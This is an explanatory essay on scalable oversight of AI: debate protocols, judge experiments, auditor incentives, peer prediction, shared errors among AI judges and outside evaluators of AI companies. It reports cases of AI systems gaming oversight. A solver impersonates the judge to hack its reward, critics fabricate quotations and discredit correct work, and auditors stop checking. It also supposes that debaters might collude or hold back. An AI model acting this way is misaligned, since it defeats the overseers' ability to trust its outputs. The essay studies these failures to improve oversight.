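*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Beth Barnes. Take a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest system claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into, say, ten intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent knows that this is false but not which interval to challenge, so it has to guess. The dishonest system then divides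 the chosen interval into ten more, and the opponent has to guess again. After five rounds, the chance that the chosen interval still contains a particular factor is only about 1 in 100,000.

This is an *obfuscated argument*, a flawed case whose flaw neither side can find. In 2020, Barnes described early debate experiments in which such arguments also came up without prompting. The models of advocates in earlier sections have no close equivalent, because in those models an advocate who can't refute a claim lacks evidence. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent is sure the claim is false but can't show the judge why.

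One answer, proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), is to require a system to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. Its opponent reads every step and picks out a faulty one, and the judge looks only at that step. The dishonest system above could not do this, because it would have to write out every attempted division, and there are far too many.

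If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest system needs only about *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a problem that takes a million steps, that is roughly 20 million. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is, so a lawyer could in principle supervise the drafting of a huge contract by reading a few sentences. The drawback is that the full argument has to be written out, so a system that reached the right conclusion in a way it can't spell out could not win.

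The 2025 protocol avoids this by giving the two systems different jobs. The *prover* breaks its claim into parts. The *estimator* only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, not find a flaw. The prover then picks one part and bets that its estimate is too high or too low. The prover's gain or loss depends on how far off the estimate was. The two systems repeat the process on that part until they reach a question that a person can answer.

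In the example of the large number, suppose that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor. The estimator can give each of the prover's ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true and the overall conclusion no chance, on the grounds that exactly one claim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. If the prover bets that one of the estimates is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. To gain on average, it would need information about which claim is false, and an estimator that can consult the same model could use that information too.

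But a dishonest estimator could say the same thing about ten claims that are all true. It would reject a correct conclusion, yet each estimate would be off by only 10 percentage points, so an honest prover would win very little by exposing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that an honest prover will do well to arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small errors about the parts can't produce a large error about the whole.

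A chain of ten steps that must all be right is not very stable. An argument from many separate studies is more stable. If 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, an estimator that denies a majority has to claim that at least ten of the 40 are wrong. It must then doubt each of the 40 by an average of 25 percentage points, and doubts that large are easier to expose. A prover with no stable argument loses even if it is right, so in effect it carries the burden of proof. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check them instead.

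Stability also affects how long training takes. With ten parts and five rounds, a system that challenges parts at random would need about 100,000 debates to catch a single hidden flaw. The new protocol would need on the order of 1,000 debates to give a useful training signal if the arguments were as stable as the one about the drug.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the proof's method of constructing it requires already knowing the right answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's computing needs grows about eightfold with each extra part, so the prover can use only a few parts at a time. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

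### Experiments with human judges

Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single system, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can often question the system. In most experiments the researchers assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time.

In the early experiments, the debaters had a long text that the judge couldn't see, and they had to persuade her with short quotations from it. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Michael and colleagues (2023) ran the first of these experiments, and according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors their human judges made with consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024)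 also found that debate helped when the text was hidden, and that it helped more when they selected for more persuasive debaters.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this suggests part of the original gain came from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge. An opponent can supply an awkward quotation that a consultant would leave out, but this helps less when the judge can already read everything.

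Two later studies used judges who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave the debaters no source text. The questions were about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The experiment had five versions and 507 human participants in total, about half of whom started with a mistaken view of the topic. The team also tried AI judges.

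The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each procedure.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| – mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| – sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 85.3 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 76.6 |

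The COVID-19 study is fairly good evidence that an opponent helps. Both procedures used the same models with the same kind of sources, so neither stronger models nor access to quotations explains the 10-point difference. However, judges in a debate heard from two systems instead of one, so some of the benefit may have come from more information. Among the sceptics alone, the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

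How much debate helps also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In the detailed results of Rahman and colleagues, judges ended up right 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If judges had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right about 70 percent of the time, they would have done as well as they did with debate, and with a more reliable consultant they would have done better. So the experiment supports replacing an adviser with debate when the adviser is often wrong or dishonest, but not when it is usually right.

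Consultancy also made people overconfident. On a scale where lower is better, their stated confidence scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Someone who always stated 50 percent confidence would have scored 0.25.

The 2026 results for people are weaker evidence than they look. Carro and colleagues report a significant improvement after debate and none after consultancy, but the debate group happened to start 10 points lower. People who are partly guessing and get an unlucky first score will tend to do better when asked again. After the two procedures, the groups were 9 points apart, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each version of the experiment. The experiment had no hidden quotations, so they can't explain the effect if it is real.

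Combining several people's judgements helped more. Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when groups of people who had read a debate voted, with votes weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added almost nothing.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters argue less well for things they don't believe. They asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions on which each model gave consistent answers. The models then argued for and against their own views before a weaker AI judge, and were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

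This gives some support to the idea that lying is harder, but the same pattern appeared in consultancy, so it doesn't depend on having an opponent. The pattern also favours the truth only if the debater's beliefs are true, and these questions had no agreed answers, so the judge's accuracy couldn't be measured. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one they expected the judge to like, even if they disagreed with it. The second debater had a significant advantage if it could read the first one's statement before replying, so experimenters often have both speak at once.

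### Experiments with AI judges

Training with debate would require far more verdicts than people could give, so an AI system would have to do most of the judging. Results with AI judges are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after either procedure in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A judge that already knows most of the answers can lose more from hearing an argument than it can gain, and a weak judge may be unable to tell good arguments from bad ones.

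Elasky and colleagues studied what determines whether debate helps. One model wrote a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison, the first model argued for its solution without a critic. This is a fairer version of consultancy because the consultant never had to defend an answer other than its own.

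Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

Debate did not always help when the debater was stronger than the judge. In one pair that didn't benefit, the debater could solve 65 percent of the coding problems alone and the judge 52 percent. In a pair that did, the figures were closer, at 74 and 65 percent. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This pattern is plausible but not established, because it is based on only five pairs.

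Opposed interests probably explain little of this gain. The critic was free to agree, so it was more like a neutral checker than an advocate. A single independent critique also produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further and argues that the systems should work together to narrow their disagreement to a simple point that the judge can check.

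Opposed interests seem to matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the setup without debate, the judge saw only the solution. As in Elasky and colleagues' comparison, nobody told the solver to defend a wrong answer.

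Without an opponent, the solver learned to fool the judge. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. When a critic earned a reward for getting the solution rejected, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. A solver trained with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

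The 2-point gain at the peak is small. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because on a task without known answers a developer could not tell when to stop training.

The same model played the solver and the critic, and the judge could see the whole problem in both versions, so the critic's opposed incentive is the most likely explanation for the improvement. In preliminary runs, critics that weren't trained alongside the solver brought no improvement, and neither did a version that allowed draws.

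The critic's incentive also caused problems. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned from the reward to attack them anyway. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic also made up quotations, and the judge often believed them. A critic that gains from every rejection will discredit good solutions if the judge lets it, just as a cross-examiner can make honest witnesses look dishonest. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one.

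### What debate could establish about a system

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer could conclude if debate training worked as its designers hope. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's safety case is about an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

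The developer would have to show that training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play, and that systems playing this well rarely give wrong answers. It would also have to show that the error rate will stay low while the system is in use, which Buhl and colleagues would ensure by continuing the debates and the training, and that the company can tolerate the errors that remain.

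Debate would therefore limit how often the system is wrong, but it wouldn't show which answers are wrong or how bad the worst one is. An error rate of 1 percent over 1,000 research questions means ten wrong answers. That is acceptable if each wastes a week of work, but not if a single one could cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues limit the damage by having the system work in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then resetting it. They also leave out questions that involve value judgements.

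The argument also depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and on judges who are right often enough about the small questions that debates end on. An opponent can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. The most doubtful assumption may be that the debaters try to win. Economic models assume this, but a system with aims of its own might avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them.

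Two copies of one model might both have a reason to hold back, much as a manufacturer and a union may both hide a study that would get their factory closed. One test would be to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's rewards hardly fall, that is evidence that it was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out this behaviour reliably, and that a strong safety argument based on debate is not currently possible.

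### Several advisers with different biases

Most users don't stage debates, but they can consult several AI systems made by different companies. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study when this serves a user as well as a single adviser with exactly her goals. Each adviser in their model tries to influence what the user does rather than to win an argument, and the advisers may have many goals in common.

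In their main example, a doctor asks AI systems which drug to prescribe. The systems care about the patient, but each also favours the drug of the company that sponsors it. Suppose there are three drugs, each with its own AI adviser. The patient's benefit runs from 0 to 1, and an adviser gets an extra 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Whichever drug the doctor chooses, one adviser gets the extra 0.3. The average of the three advisers' payoffs is therefore the patient's benefit plus 0.1, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

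Now suppose the advisers are hiding something that would raise the patient's benefit by 0.05 on average if the doctor knew it. If any of them told her, she might switch from one company's drug to another's, but the sponsors' gains and losses would cancel out. The advisers' combined payoff would rise by 0.15, so at least one of them would gain from telling her. Their silence therefore can't be an equilibrium, and in equilibrium she does as well as she would with a perfectly loyal adviser.

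In general, the user's goal must equal a weighted average of the advisers' goals, plus a constant. She doesn't need to know the weights. If this match is only approximate, with an error of up to *ε*, she loses at most 2*ε*. In the example, adding a fourth drug with no sponsor would make the average favour the other three by 0.1. The closest match would then be off by 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1.

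The benefit here comes entirely from offsetting biases. The proof needs no checkable quotations because it assumes that each adviser commits to a fixed way of responding, as a company does when it releases a model, and that the user knows how each adviser responds. She can then work out what any answer implies. Real users know much less about how a model decides what to tell them. The proof also assumes that the advisers all have the same information and that any one of them could tell her enough to find the best choice. This resembles Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition that each party must be able to add information on its own.

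Collina and colleagues relax the last assumption so that an adviser only has to give the user a good estimate of how well each option would turn out. The user then picks options at random, favouring those that look better. This makes the guarantee much weaker. With ten options and estimates accurate to within 0.001, their formulas still allow a loss of about 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, although the actual loss may be smaller. More simply, the user can try out all the advisers and then rely only on the best. The advisers then compete to be chosen, which pushes them to be useful, and the result no longer depends on how information is distributed.

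They also tested whether a user's goals are likely to be close to some average of the advisers' goals. They had a model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and up to 100 rewordings of it to represent the advisers. The best weighted average of the advisers' ratings was much closer to the user's ratings than any single adviser's were. They found the same with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls. These tests support the assumption about goals, but not the prediction that competing advisers will tell real users the truth.

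*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users and weakens its condition, so that it can cover companies that care about how many people buy a product or vote for a candidate.

Adding advisers doesn't help if they all share the same bias. If every AI company gains when people spend longer talking to its system, any average of the companies' goals will also favor longer conversations. None of their systems would then have a reason to tell a user that she would be better off logging out.

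## Rewarding AI systems that check other AI systems

A debate needs a judge who hears both sides of every question. In a simpler arrangement, one AI system does the work and another checks it for mistakes. Developers can train both, and the checker's incentive is then a training reward, a number that makes the behaviour that produced it more frequent. This effect doesn't depend on the model having any desire for the reward or awareness of it.

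As with debate, the developer spends no money on rewards and can make penalties as large as it likes, but it still has to choose how strong each reward should be. When both systems are learning, a reward for one also changes what the other learns to do.

### The solver and the auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one AI system checking another as a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check the answers. In the simplest version, a check always reveals whether an answer is good. The solver gains a little from a bad answer, because ordinary training often favours a plausible guess over "I don't know", but it loses more if the auditor catches the bad answer. The auditor gains *R* for each bad answer it catches. It loses *C* on every check, and a further *F* for the false alarm if the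 answer was good.

If a share *p* of the answers are good, the auditor earns an average of (1 − *p*)*R* − *pF* − *C* per check. Checking is worthwhile only while *p* is below (*R* − *C*)/(*R* + *F*). With *R* = 10, *F* = 2 and *C* = 1, that threshold is 75 percent. Suppose the solver gains an extra 1 from a bad answer and loses 4 if caught. The solver then benefits from giving bad answers as long as the auditor checks fewer than a quarter of them.

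If the solver gives mostly bad answers, the auditor learns to check everything. The solver then learns to give good answers, the auditor learns to stop checking, and bad answers become worthwhile again. The two are in balance only when 75 percent of answers are good and the auditor checks 25 percent of all answers, and training may never settle at those rates.

In equilibrium, harsher penalties for the solver don't increase the share of good answers. Raising the solver's penalty for getting caught from 4 to 8 would mean the auditor needed to check only 12.5 percent of answers to deter it, but the share of good answers would stay at 75 percent, because that share depends only on the auditor's rewards. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 10 to 22 would increase the share to 87.5 percent. Researchers who study inspections of people call the ineffectiveness of harsher penalties the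 paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishment did reduce inspection, but it also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.

An auditor rewarded only for catching bad answers faces no penalty for false alarms (*F* = 0), so it checks whenever the share of bad answers is above *C*/*R*. With a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, it stops checking once fewer than 10 percent of answers are bad. To keep it checking a solver that is wrong 1 percent of the time, the developer would have to raise the reward to 100. The larger reward costs nothing in itself, but the auditor would then call for a check even when it had very little reason to suspect an error, and checks may be expensive for the developer.

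Agarwal and colleagues suggest also having a trusted judge check a random sample of the answers the auditor passes, and penalising the auditor for any mistakes the judge finds. This makes it riskier for the auditor to report no errors, but the penalty applies less often as the solver improves. Another remedy is to plant violations deliberately, which the economist David Rahman showed can keep a monitor honest. If a tenth of the answers contained planted errors that the auditor couldn't tell from real ones, a reward of 10 would be enough to keep it checking however good the solver became.

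### An experiment with programming tasks

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. In one version, a controller switched between eight sets of rewards during training and favoured those that had led to better results. The table shows how often the solver gave a wrong answer on tasks it had not trained on.

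| Training | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, simple rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, more detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The changing rewards cut wrong answers by more than half, mostly because the solver learned when to decline a task. When the researchers forced it to attempt every task, it failed 58 percent of them. It failed 86 percent of the tasks it would have declined, so it was mostly declining tasks it couldn't solve.

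On 400 problems from another collection, the same solver was wrong 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the version with simple rewards, but it scored lower on the researchers' overall measure. That measure gave 0.5 points for a wrong program that the auditor caught and 0.1 for declining, so a solver could score well by guessing if the auditor was likely to catch its errors. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

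In the version with detailed fixed rewards, the auditor was declining to test 99.7 percent of programs partway through training. The penalties may explain this. The auditor lost 1 point for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for declining to test a bad program. If it often wrote faulty tests, declining would have been the safer choice however good the solver was. Agarwal and colleagues instead say, consistent with the model, that the solver had improved and left the auditor too little to catch. But the solver was still wrong on about 60 percent of the new tasks at the end of training.

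Small rewards can also have large effects on a solver. When the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it 0.1 points for declining, it learned to decline 97.5 percent of tasks.

### Paying evaluators for agreement

In that experiment, the researchers could run each program to see whether it worked. Often, though, there is no known right answer to check an evaluator's report against. In those cases, *peer prediction* can reward an evaluator when its report helps predict another evaluator's report.

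Suppose two evaluators judge whether answers are good or bad, and half are good. Judging an answer properly takes effort worth 0.3 to an evaluator and gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time. Two honest evaluators who err independently will agree 68 percent of the time, whereas two who guess would agree only 50 percent of the time. A common scheme pays them for agreement beyond chance, here 0.1 for each percentage point.

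But the checkers can also agree on something easier to observe than quality. Suppose half the answers are long, and length is unrelated to quality.

| What both evaluators do | How often they agree | Agreement by chance | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each answer properly | 68% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Call every answer good | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Call long answers good and short ones bad | 100% | 50% | 5 |

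The scheme deters evaluators from always giving the same verdict, but it rewards them most for judging by length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that in some situations every evaluator would be better off coordinating on an easy signal such as length. This holds for any scheme that relies only on the evaluators' reports, without advance information about what patterns to expect in them.

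The developer could instead have a trusted expert check a few of the answers. The evaluator earns the same bonus for agreeing with the expert on those, and a flat amount for the rest. If the expert is always right, an evaluator who works agrees with her 80 percent of the time, which is 30 percentage points more than chance. Working therefore earns the evaluator an average of 3 more than guessing on each answer the expert checks. If the expert checks one answer in ten, the average gain is 0.3 per answer, enough to cover the effort of 0.3 whatever the other evaluator does.

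Adding peer prediction for the unchecked answers means the expert has to check more of them. Evaluators who judge by length would still earn 5 on every unchecked answer, so the expert would have to check about 56 percent of answers before both evaluators earned more by working. In all the schemes of this type that Gao and colleagues examined, checks alone never need more expert time than the combination. Their comparison counts only the expert's time and ignores the size of the rewards. This suits the case they had in mind, students marking each other's work for course credit, and it also suits training rewards. A marking system based on checks alone worked well over three years in a large class.

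### Peer prediction with language models

Language models can assign a probability to a whole written answer, so a peer prediction scheme can score essays and explanations as well as yes-or-no verdicts. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had one model predict a system's answer with and without seeing another system's answer to the same question. The other system's score was how much its answer improved the prediction.

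The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it on peer prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary AI judge choosing between answers worked less well, even with 7 billion parameters.

Weak predictors were often better at exposing deception. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

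The scores are noisy for individual questions. An honest copy outscored a deceptive one on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the models. Across topics, higher scores went with higher accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but with lower accuracy in general knowledge (−0.56). In one test with four participants, the scheme favoured the deceptive ones once they made up half the group. It was more resistant to this with a weaker predictor, but not reliably so when three of the four were deceptive.

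In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) show a model two answers and ask the simpler question of whether both come from the same source, such as the same news article. If the model correctly identifies 90 percent of the pairs that share a source and 80 percent of the pairs that don't, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A system that only distorts or leaves out what it read can't raise the true value of this measure, because those changes can only lose information about the source.

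The researchers tested the method on translations, summaries and peer reviews, some written by systems told to be faithful and others by systems told to distort the content or make little effort. On average, the method scored a pair of faithful answers higher than a pair with one unreliable answer 73 percent of the time. The figure for an ordinary judge based on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, was 66 percent, even though the judge could consult a reference and the researchers combined its verdicts over many comparisons. For peer reviews, the figures were only 54 and 48 percent, and guessing would give 50.

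On one set of summaries, the new method stayed at 71 to 76 percent when the text was altered with tricks such as odd capital letters or padding, while the judge fell to 54 to 67 percent. But the advantage may depend on the model. When Robertson and Koyejo used Llama-3.3-70B on two of the datasets, the judge with a reference separated good systems from bad ones better than the new method did.

The tricks also raised the new method's raw scores, because answers with the same odd pattern look more alike. Robertson and Koyejo did not test a system that deliberately fills its answers with details another system is likely to mention, whether or not they are useful. Such a system could earn a high score from an easy signal, much like evaluators who judge by length.

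### Habits and shared errors

Economic models assume that evaluators respond to their current incentives, but an AI model responds only during training, and only gradually. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, with about the same total training, changing the rewards 40 times worked better than changing them 80 or 160 times, apparently because the models needed time to adapt. Each schedule was run only once.

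After training, a model keeps the habits it learned, even if the rewards that produced them no longer apply. A spot check after release will change its behaviour only if the developer uses the result to retrain it. Habits can also be useful. Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction could rank ordinary models that had never been trained on its scores. Those models had no incentive to score well, so any honesty reflected in the scores must have come from earlier training.

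The schemes also work best if evaluators make independent mistakes, which is doubtful when they are copies of one model or were trained on similar data. Suppose a solver and an auditor are each right on 90 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, the auditor will be wrong about 10 percent of the questions that the solver gets wrong. But if they are right or wrong together on 91 percent of all questions, instead of the 82 percent expected by chance, the auditor will be wrong about 55 percent of them. The auditor then has less reason to check. If it receives a reward of 10 for each error it catches, a check that costs 1 earns it only 0.45 on average. Shared errors also undermine peer prediction, because two copies that make the same mistake are rewarded for agreeing.

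*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Nine AI judges marked other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly explained by the models' accuracy, but the relationship remained significant for every judge after controlling for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

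Studies differ on how strongly judges favour models from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two judges raised the win rates of smaller models from their own families by only 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points.

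Other recent studies, however, found that AI judges favour answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions, and judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges placed the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also compared different judges' treatment of the same model, and found that every family it tested got extra support from its own judge. The effect shrank by 61 percent after adjusting for the probability each judge assigned to the wording of the answers, so much of the favouritism may be a preference for familiar text.

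Agreement between related models is weak evidence that an answer is right. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reasoned independently, because they saw the same test questions in training, or because they inherited the same way of deciding. Their answers alone can't show which of these explains the agreement.

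Using an auditor from a different family helps, though not always. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested whether a second model could correct one that had been misled. When the first model had been misled by a false appeal to authority, a second model from the same family raised accuracy from 66.5 to 74.0 percent. An auditor from another family did better on three of the four kinds of bias tested, but the best auditor depended on the bias. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so suitably different auditors may also become harder to find.

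## Outside evaluators of AI companies

Investors, regulators and the public can't rely only on checks that an AI developer runs on its own systems, because the developer gains from a favourable result. But outsiders usually need the developer's help to run their own checks. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that the leading AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public gets to read.

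### Who pays and who grants access

Developers publish long assessments of their own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe is low. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developer didn't intend. The report includes a review of its argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Employees who write such reports earn salaries, which are low-powered incentives, but they often own shares too, and Anthropic was preparing that autumn to sell its shares to the public.

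Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have public funding and salaried staff, so they earn nothing directly from a favourable report. But they can't normally test an unreleased model unless the company lets them, and that access can lapse. *AI #190*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, lists the British institute as having regained access, so it must have been without access for a time.

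The best-known non-profit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley. Beth Barnes founded it after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It relies on donations, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

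These formal incentives are low-powered, but evaluators also have an informal incentive to protect their future access to the companies. METR lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, and it did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. If American developers stopped cooperating, METR could still test their models after release, but it would lose most of its information about what happens inside the companies.

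Commercial firms have the most familiar conflict of interest, because the company that commissions an evaluation usually pays for it and can take its next contract elsewhere, as bond issuers can with rating agencies. The fee may be flat, but the prospect of repeat business is a high-powered incentive to please the client. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. A commercial firm can easily give up the shares, but to do without the developer's funding it needs someone else to pay its fee.

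In October 2026, Anthropic described three tiers of access for outside evaluators. The table is based on *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
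| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Much the same as tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops and office space, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction as long as they don't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on more limited terms than METR's.

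Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after SecureBio reviewed the part of the August report about chemical and biological weapons. An evaluator in that position might reasonably suspect that a harsh review would count against it, though Anthropic may only want to see whether SecureBio can keep secrets.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A single case suggests that an evaluator can publish a harsh review without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey behind the argument provided little evidence about the overall risk. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much more data than before, though by then political pressure had given Anthropic other reasons to appear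 open.

The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's argument about misaligned models. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

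In November, METR published two more documents. The larger one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the increase came from AI itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data and interviewed researchers, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

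| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | About 11 weeks of internal data, interviews and the internal risk report |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any of it | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October review but removed nothing from it, probably because METR had seen little confidential information. With more access, METR could reach better-informed conclusions but show readers less of the evidence for them.

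An unused veto can also affect a report, because reviewers who know about it may leave out criticisms, and readers can't see what was left out. In this case the published criticisms were severe enough to suggest that METR didn't hold back much.

### Reading a report with parts missing

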